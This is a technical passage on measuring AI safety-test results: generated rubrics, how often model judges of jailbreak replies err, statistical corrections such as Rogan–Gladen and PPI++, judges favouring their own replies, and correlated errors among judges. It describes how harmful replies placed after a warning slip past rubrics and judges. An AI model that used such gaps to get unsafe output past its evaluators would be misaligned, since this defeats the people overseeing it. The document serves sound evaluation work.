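A model's rubric may leave out criteria that the model itself generated. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for reviewing legal and business documents. On four new tasks, the full set of generated criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The top 60 in an automatic ranking covered only 34.9%, although 60 criteria chosen using the experts' list could have covered the full 87.6%.

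The automatic ranking placed criteria higher when they resembled many others in the pool, so a rare but important one could rank near the bottom. A safety rubric could lose a criterion about warnings followed by instructions, for example. Searching the documents from a new angle, such as following each contract clause, added six to ten points of coverage, while more attempts from the same angle added at most 1.5. The same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts', and no human checked its work, so the exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them.

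In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) retrieve questions similar to the new one and give the model the experts' rubrics for them as examples to imitate. They tested this method on ResearchRubrics, a set of research tasks, and on HealthBench, OpenAI's larger collection of health conversations with physicians' rubrics. Without examples, the model's rubrics were not much like the experts'. With 20 retrieved examples per HealthBench question, they were more similar and better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones. The method needs a stock of good rubrics for similar requests, which an evaluator working on a new language or a new kind of harm may not have.

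Rubricon, from October 2026, does without such a stock. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe three stages:

1. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's replies from a weaker model's.
2. The system adds criteria. Among other things, it has a model write bad replies that the rubric might miss, and replies that meet every criterion but may still be incomplete. Another model looks for faults in them, and each new fault becomes a criterion.
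3. The system removes criteria that weaker models meet more often than stronger ones, or that an evasive reply could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight models' replies to each question with the generated rubric and with the experts' rubric, then compared the two rankings. The average correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. On HealthBench, the figures were 0.388 and 0.365. The faulty replies in the second stage produced most of the improvement in the first round. They still recommend that experts review every rubric, and a correlation of about 0.4 supports that advice.

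The third stage could remove important criteria from a safety test, because a more capable model is not always safer. Suppose the stronger model leaves out the steps for making a poison in 60% of its replies, and the weaker one does so in 80% because it often doesn't know them. The difference is −20 points, and Rubricon removes any criterion below −10, so it would delete the most important one. A safety evaluator who borrows the method should compare replies that specialists have already labelled safe and unsafe, instead of replies from stronger and weaker models.

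### Validating a rubric

The first step is to check that the rubric covers the whole policy. Someone who knows the policy should list the ways a reply could break it before seeing the generated rubric, because a fluent list of criteria makes it harder to notice what is missing. The reviewer then matches each item on their list to a criterion in the rubric. Rubricon's second stage is also worth doing by hand. In this stage, the reviewer tries to write a reply that breaks the policy but still passes the rubric.

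Next, the evaluator tries the rubric on replies already known to be safe or unsafe. The set should include clear refusals, refusals that repeat the request, plain instructions, instructions after a warning, and harmless answers on sensitive topics. If the rubric passes every reply of one harmful type, it probably lacks a criterion for that type. This check finds only the types that someone thought to include, so a specialist should also read a random sample of real replies that passed. In the example above, about 940 replies passed, including 40 unsafe ones that passed because of the omission. A specialist who reads 70 of the passed replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 40.

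The third step is to delete one criterion at a time and recalculate the failure rate. Suppose the evaluator has repaired the rubric and gets these results:

| Criterion removed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Gives usable instructions after a warning | 6.0% |
| Names a supplier of illegal goods | 9.9% |
| Helps to hide evidence of a crime | 10.0% |

Removing the criterion about warnings changes the result by four points, so its wording deserves the closest check. Removing the last criterion changes nothing, but that alone is no reason to drop it, because another criterion may catch the same replies, or the harm may be rare and serious. If the judge marks each criterion in a separate call, the evaluator can recalculate the score from the stored verdicts. If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, removing one criterion may change how it marks the others, so it has to score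 the replies again. This test can't show whether the rubric is missing a criterion.

Comparing independently written rubrics can reveal criteria that one of them omits. Two people, or a person and a model, each write a rubric from the policy, and one judge applies both to the same replies. If one rubric gives a failure rate of 6% and the other 10%, the evaluator reads the replies that failed under only one rubric and will soon notice the warnings in them. Two rubrics from the same model are a weaker check because they may share an omission. Li and colleagues combine criteria from several models for this reason.

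Each of these steps may lead the evaluator to change the rubric, and a rubric adjusted until it handles 200 replies correctly may do worse on others. The last trial should therefore use new replies. The evaluator should also finalize the rubric before scoring the target model, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the result.

### When experts disagree

All of this relies on experts, and their rubrics are far from perfect. Qi and colleagues found human rubrics misaligned or too rigid three times as often as generated ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their matches, ordinary generated ones 40%, and the study's own automated ones 70%. Tkachenko and colleagues left out a set of chemistry tasks because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent. They also noticed that HealthBench's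 human-written example replies did not score highly on its physicians' rubrics.

This weakens any claim that treats an expert rubric as the truth. For instance, a correlation of 0.4 with an expert's ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second expert's rubric would match that ranking. The objection applies less to the checks above, which use a second rubric to find replies worth reading. Two experts who look at the same reply may resolve their disagreement by finding that one of them forgot a case.

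Other disagreements are about the policy. One expert may think that general facts about a poison are acceptable after a warning, and another may not. The developer has to settle this by deciding what the policy forbids, since adding criteria or judges won't. Until then, the evaluator can report the failure rate under both readings. If the two rates are 6% and 10%, the Swahili model is under the 12% limit either way. If they are 10% and 14%, its release depends on which reading the developer chooses.

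## Measuring and correcting the errors of a model judge

A judge can misapply a rubric even when the rubric reflects the policy accurately. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by having both people and the judge label a sample of replies, called a calibration set. The evaluator can also use these labels to correct the failure rate, but the corrected rate is often less precise than the original rate appears to be.

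### How often judges are wrong in safety tests

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four model judges with human labellers on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained to label replies. The other three were general chat models given a short rubric. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as the truth.

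Gao reports each judge's recall (also called sensitivity) and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The last two columns below follow from those figures. People found about 270 of the replies harmful, a failure rate of 45.3%.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Failure rate by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84% | 52.9% |
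| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 3.0% |

The same replies therefore produce failure rates from 3% to 53%. A judge with high precision can still get the failure rate wrong. When Qwen2.5 7B flagged a reply, it was nearly always right, but it missed more than four fifths of the harmful replies.

The three general judges were small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a leading model with a careful prompt may do much better. The classifier had an advantage because its developers built this dataset to validate it. Gao also found that the wording around harmful content can change a judge's verdict, so error rates measured on one style of reply may not apply to another.

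*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for specialised judges, including the HarmBench classifier. The researchers used five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, the four judges averaged below 60% accuracy.

The error rate of almost half applies only to replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People labelled only those replies because labelling all of them would have cost too much. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe replies and 900 safe ones, and 860 of the safe ones are refusals that any judge would pass. A judge that guesses on the other 140 will judge about 930 of the 1,000 replies correctly, an accuracy of 93%, but will miss about half of the unsafe ones.

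The study is more informative about false alarms. People checked 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged and rated 1,437 of them harmful, so about 78% of those flags were wrong. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked, and a judge may use a different standard.

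False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts and one flag counts as success. If a judge has a specificity of 99% and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

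Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges had got wrong.

A judge can still do well on other replies. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in that study, agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), and all five of its errors were false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the combination of judges that had the best balance of errors among those tested, but that combination still passes 16.4% of unsafe replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a model that never failed would have a measured failure rate of about 38%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore warns against reading its absolute rates as precise.

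### Disagreement in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes tests that government-backed safety institutes and offices ran in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, sent them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and used a third model to judge the replies. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or lower in the other four languages, including English and Swahili.

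Errors occurred most often when a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful content. A faulty rubric can cause the same errors, but here the criteria already ruled out replies that enable a crime, so the errors came from the judge.

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts, which show how misleading an agreement rate can be:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to people | 81 | 30 |
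| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable replies that the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Agreement on whether a reply was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

Agreement is higher for Model 2 because it failed less often, even though the judge missed a larger share of its failures. A judge that passed every reply would have agreed with people 92.5% of the time.

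The human reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them less likely to disagree. The low figure for Swahili should also be read with caution, because many of the replies were partly or entirely in English. The Kenyan reviewers found that the judge had failed to recognise a refusal beginning with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't" and had flagged an off-topic but harmless answer about a hacked tax account. The tests took place in early 2025, so newer judges may make fewer such mistakes.

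### Recovering the true rate from the judge's count

Medical screening has the same problem, since an imperfect test gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It starts from the sum that gave 12.5% in the Swahili test, here in general form:

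flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a model fails on 1% of items and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge flags 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.87% of replies. Only 23% of those flags (0.90 / 3.87) are correct. The correction recovers the true failure rate: (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%.

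Gao and the coin-flip study use a simpler correction, multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision. This gives the share of all cases that the judge flagged correctly, which is close to the true rate only if the judge misses very few real cases. For the HarmBench classifier, it gives 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.2%, close to the 45.3% that people found. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gives 7.9%.

Precision also changes with the failure rate. If the target model failed only 1% of the time, the HarmBench classifier's precision would drop from 83.5% to about 6%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator therefore can't apply a precision figure from one test to another with a very different failure rate.

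### What a small calibration set does to the interval

The 1% above is exact only because the example assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. In practice, they come from a calibration set. Suppose the judge flags 387 of 10,000 replies, and the calibration set has 100 unsafe replies, of which the judge flags 90, and 100 safe ones, of which it passes 97. The standard error of the corrected rate is

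√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1),

where p is the flagged rate, t the corrected rate, se and sp the sensitivity and specificity, n the number of test replies, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of safe and unsafe replies in the calibration set.

The three terms under the root are 0.0000037, 0.000285 and 0.0000001. The standard error is therefore about 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 4.8%. Lee and colleagues' version, which adjusts for small samples, gives 0 to 4.1%. Either way, the evaluator can't tell whether the model fails on one reply in 25 or almost never.

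Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. A judge that passes 97 of 100 safe replies could easily have a true specificity of 96.1%, and it would then flag about 390 replies from a model that never failed. Running more test prompts would hardly help, because the first term is already tiny.

Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points by assigning about 186 of the 200 labels to safe replies and 14 to unsafe ones. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 1,800 labelled safe replies.

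People could get roughly the same precision without a judge by reading about 380 random replies from the test. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, when the target model fails half the time. The requirement is stricter when failures are rare. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

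### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the failure rate. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the test replies, measures how far the judge's failure count on that sample differs from theirs, and uses the difference to correct the judge's count for the rest.

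Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 Swahili replies and find 24 unsafe (12%). The judge flagged 28 of those 200 (14%) and 97 of the other 800 (12.1%). Its rate on the labelled replies was 2 percentage points too high, so the estimated unsafe rate is 12.1% − 2% = 10.1%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is a poor guide:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the labelled replies).

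If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if it is 1, the estimate is the basic method's 10.1%. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives 12% + 0.5 × (12.1% − 14%) = 11.1%. The judge flagged a larger share of the labelled replies (14%) than of the others (12.1%), which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain a disproportionate number of failures, so the method lowers the human estimate of 12%.

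Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the typical error of each method. With the Swahili judge's true error rates and 200 random labels, they produce these results:

| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Judge's count without correction | 2.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.8 |
| 200 human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.1 |
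| PPI++ | 1.7 |

Rogan–Gladen removes the judge's systematic error but adds so much random error that the total does not improve. PPI++ does best, but its 95% interval still extends about 3.3 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to determine whether the model is under the 12% limit.

Chen and colleagues prove that even the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on data about whether people preferred Claude Opus 4 or other models, using human labels for a tenth of the data. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. Judging which reply people prefer is harder than spotting a plain refusal, so the difference between the methods should be smaller in many safety tests.

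The benefit of PPI++ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction about equal to the square of that correlation. By this rule, the reduction is up to 46% in the Swahili test, but only 20% in the example with a 1% failure rate.

With few human labels, PPI++ may not help. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that it beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a marginal improvement in an experiment where judge and human preferences were only weakly correlated.

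### When the calibration set comes from somewhere else

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample from the test itself. Suppose the Swahili evaluator instead reuses an old calibration set with 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies. The judge misses 20 of the unsafe replies and flags five of the safe ones, so it undercounts unsafe replies by 15 out of 200, or 7.5 percentage points. Adding 7.5 points to the 12.5% from the test gives 20%, twice the true rate of 10%.

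The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct rate in this case, (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of unsafe replies differs between the calibration set and the test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This matters when failures are rare, because an evaluator may need to collect unsafe replies from elsewhere to measure sensitivity at all.

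Correcting the judge's results with an older labelled set relies on a strong assumption that the judge makes the same errors on the new replies. If the old set contains openly compliant replies and the new ones hide harmful content behind warnings, the judge's sensitivity will probably be lower on the new ones. If the evaluator can label replies from the current test, using a random sample with PPI++ is usually better. Older or deliberately balanced sets need Rogan–Gladen and a check that the assumption holds.

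### Where correction breaks down

The denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate, so its count contains no information about the failure rate.

A small J magnifies calibration errors. When failures are rare, a one-point error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1/J points. That is 1.1 points for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, 2.2 points for the MLCommons judges, and almost 19 points for Qwen2.5 3B in Gao's study. PPI++ is less affected because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the result depends increasingly on the human labels.

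The correction can also produce a negative failure rate. The judge with a specificity of 0.97 should wrongly flag about 3% of replies from a model that never fails. If it flags only 2.5%, the corrected rate is −0.6%. Evaluators usually replace a negative rate with zero, but they still need to report the upper end of the interval.

When a judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give a corrected rate above zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity, because the formula's numerator is then specificity minus one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

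The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. The gate's decisions depended only on technical failures and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's quality scores. The study is therefore better evidence about the poor connection between the judge and the gate than about what language models can detect.

A lack of flags can be informative if the evaluator knows that the judge works. If a judge catches 80% of failures and flags none of 100 replies, this suggests a failure rate below about 3.7%, because at that rate the chance of no flags is (1 − 0.8 × 0.037)¹⁰⁰, or 5%. The same result from a gate that caught none of 23 known defects is almost uninformative. An evaluator whose judge flags nothing should therefore test it on replies that people already know to be unsafe.

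### When the judge makes more errors on one model

A judge whose error rates differ between models can make equally safe models appear to fail at different rates, as in the earlier Swahili comparison. Suppose models A and B both fail 5% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 for both, but a specificity of 0.99 on A's replies and 0.95 on B's.

- Model A: 0.80 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.0%
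- Model B: 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.8%

With 1,000 replies from each model, this gap is more than three standard errors, so it would be statistically significant even though A is not safer.

Correcting both models' rates with the same calibration set widens the false gap between them. If the evaluator measures the judge only on A's replies, the correction leaves A at 5.0% but moves B to (0.0875 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = 9.8%. If the evaluator pools the two models' replies and uses the average specificity of 0.97, the corrected rates are 2.5% for A and 7.5% for B. In both cases the gap grows from 3.8 points to about 4.9. A separate calibration set for each model would give 5% for both.

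*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in a knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration widened that false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate calibration correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

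Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between the two. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that sharing a calibration set could bias the comparison. But a small difference is not enough to justify sharing one. On maths questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the differences in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still favoured Qwen by 8.9 points.

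A judge can have the same J on two models but make very different errors on each. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.70 on the first model, and 0.70 and 0.90 on the second. J is 0.60 on both, but if each model fails 5% of the time, the measured failure rate is 33% for the first and 13% for the second. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

A judge's error rate can vary between prompts as well as between models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often models make claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different kinds of follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% with one kind of prompt to 33.3% with another. Each kind of prompt had only 48 replies, so chance could explain much of that range.

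Crayton then checked one comparison on the same 300 pairs of models and questions. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A separate rater found an increase of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. That rater was also a language model, so the study shows how much the result depends on the choice of rater, but not which of the two was right.

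Labelling the comparison directly was more useful than correcting the scorer. For another pair of prompts, the Rogan–Gladen correction, with 48 calibration replies per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Direct labels for all 300 pairs gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare two models should have people label both models' replies to the same prompts.

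Flipping the judge's labels at random is a common robustness check, but it does not rule out systematic bias, such as a judge that is harsher on one model's style. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed similar across 1,000 simulations of this kind, and acknowledges this limitation.

### Judges that prefer their own replies

A judge may be more lenient towards its own replies or those of a closely related model. In a safety test, this would lower the judge's sensitivity on those models' replies and make the models look safer.

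Researchers often measure this self-preference by comparing the scores a judge gives its own replies with those it gives other models' replies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the judge's own replies may be better, so it compares the judge's score for its own replies with a separate "gold" judgment of their quality. If a judge gives its own replies 8 and the others 7, the raw gap is 1 point. If the gold judgment of its own replies is 7.9, the bias is 0.1 points.

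In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge selections of story constraints from a shared list. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they no longer favored their own. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

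Evaluators should therefore remove model names from whatever the judge reads. That may not be enough in a safety test, because ordinary replies have a style that a judge could favour. Vij and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family for this reason. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity separately on replies from its own family and from other families, since self-preference can also make error rates differ between models.

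### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the result towards what the human labellers would have found, which is not always the truth. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models abandon a position when users challenge it. On 30 replies, two people agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.40, and the judge's agreement with them was between 0.41 and 0.47, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison is rough with so few replies, and it does not show that the judge or either person was right.

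Human annotators also miss defects. In the study of the ordering agent, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations that only one annotator flagged, the other had missed a real defect.

Small human errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the reviewers miss 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. They will label about 1.9% of replies unsafe (0.90% correctly and 0.99% wrongly), and any correction based on their labels will estimate a failure rate of about 1.9% instead of 1%. Because more than half of their "unsafe" labels are wrong, even a perfect judge measured against them will appear to have a sensitivity of only 48%.

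Having a second reviewer read every reply that the first labelled unsafe would remove most of these false alarms, and would add about 19 readings in a sample of 1,000 replies. The second reviewer should also read a random sample of the replies labelled safe, to find out how many failures the first one missed. Rereading only the replies on which people and the judge disagree takes less work, but it misses any mistake they share. In Gao's study, harmless-looking framing that misled the judges also misled a human annotator in two cases. Reviewers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, as the Japanese team recommended after its own reviewers had been able to see it.

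Some disagreements come from the definition of harm. In the ten-language exercise, French and English reviewers judged similar replies about disabling copyright protection differently because they disagreed about how much detail made a reply usable. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested for a violation, since the copyright had expired in Canada. As with the rubric, the developer has to settle such questions, and should do so before anyone labels the calibration set.

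## Adding up the errors of several model-made parts

Even a perfect correction for the judge's errors fixes only the last part of the test. If the Swahili test also has garbled prompts and an incomplete rubric, all these errors affect the same published figure, some raising it and others lowering it.

### The Swahili test from end to end

Suppose the target model fails on 10% of valid prompts. Of the 1,000 prompts, 150 have lost their harmful meaning and produce no failures. In a quarter of the failures on the other 850, the model gives a warning and then the harmful instructions, and the generated rubric has no criterion for this. The judge catches 80% of the failures that the rubric covers.

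| Step | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items only | | 10% |
| 15% of the items are defective | 10% × 0.85 | 8.5% |
| The rubric omits a quarter of the failures | 8.5% × 0.75 | 6.4% |
| The judge catches 80% of the rest | 6.4% × 0.80 | 5.1% |
| The judge also flags 2% of all other replies | 5.1% + 0.02 × 93.6% | 7.0% |

If the judge raised no false alarms, the evaluator would report 5.1%, about half the true rate. If the judge's specificity is 98%, the reported rate rises to 7.0%. This is closer to the true rate only because false alarms, about a quarter of the flags, offset some of the missing failures.

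With the original judge's specificity of 95%, the test would report a failure rate of 9.8%, which is almost exactly right even though nearly half of the flags are false and the test finds only about half of the failures it should. If the evaluator switched to a judge with no false alarms, the reported rate would drop to 5.1%, so improving one part of the test can make its result less accurate.

The errors also cancel out only near one failure rate. The same instrument would give a failure rate of 6.0% for a model that truly fails 2% of the time and 19.3% for one that fails 30% of the time.

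The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn the 7.0% into 6.4%, not 10%, because it cannot recover failures that the prompts could not trigger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method with the same limit. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. In the paper's experiments, the basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods.

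Human labels can correct both the rubric's error and the judge's if the labellers follow the policy instead of the generated rubric. The corrected estimate is then 8.5%, and only the defective prompts still distort it.

The evaluator could correct that error too by dividing 8.5% by 0.85, the share of sound prompts, but each correction adds uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator estimates the share of bad prompts from a sample of 100, of which 15 are bad, and the share of failures the rubric misses from a sample of 40, of which it misses 10. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 6% to 14%, which includes the 12% limit.

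The calculation also assumes that defects are spread evenly across topics. In an earlier example, a model failed on 30% of self-harm requests and 5% of the rest. If all 150 defective prompts were about self-harm, the test would miss 45 failures instead of 15, and the failure rate after the first step would be 5.5% instead of 8.5%.

Finally, each rate must be measured on the cases left after the previous step. If the evaluator measured the judge's sensitivity on all failures, including those the rubric omits, the calculation would count some of the missed failures twice.

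### Two checks with the same blind spots

An evaluator might try to reduce these errors by having two models check the prompts. Suppose each model misses 20% of the 150 defective prompts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or six prompts. If both models miss the same prompts, 30 remain undetected and the second check adds nothing.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each check misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

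m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, this is 4% + 8% = 12%, or 18 prompts.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies.

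Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. A judge often accepted a wrong answer that it would also have given, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. In a safety test, a judge that fails to identify a chemical as dangerous could similarly pass a reply from a target model that makes the same mistake.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

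The study also used 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The effective number of judges in the table is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the k actual judges. It does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
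|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On these pairs, a vote among the three leading models was slightly less accurate than those models were on average. Adding weaker models to the vote helped because they made different mistakes. On the general test, adding them lowered accuracy from 93.3% with the three leading models to 91.5% with all eleven.

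Wrong reference labels may explain part of the correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly seems to make the same error. This matters most for accurate judges, which make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect, but they used a group of weaker judges.

Agreement among many models can therefore be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited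 number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The sentence pairs come from a dataset built to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

A majority vote can also discard correct answers from individual models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

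For the Swahili prompts, checking with a second model is still worthwhile because it costs little, but a Swahili speaker is more likely to notice faults that the first model misses. To measure how often the two models miss the same faults, the evaluator can give both a set of prompts with known defects and count how many they both miss.

### One model that writes the test and judges it

Blind spots overlap most when one model does two jobs. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, three models each had an advantage when translating texts they had written, even though an independent program scored the translations. In another version of the experiment, the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations.

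The researchers defined self-bias as the difference between a model's average rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. For example, Claude's average rank was 1.12 on the tests it wrote and judged and 1.67 on the other models' tests, so it ranked 0.55 places higher on its own tests.

| Model | Advantage when it only wrote the texts (places) | Advantage when it wrote and judged (places) |
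|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

A shift of half a place is large when there are only three places. Each model ranked first on average on the tests it both wrote and judged, so an evaluator could have named any of the three as the best translator by choosing which model wrote and judged the tests.

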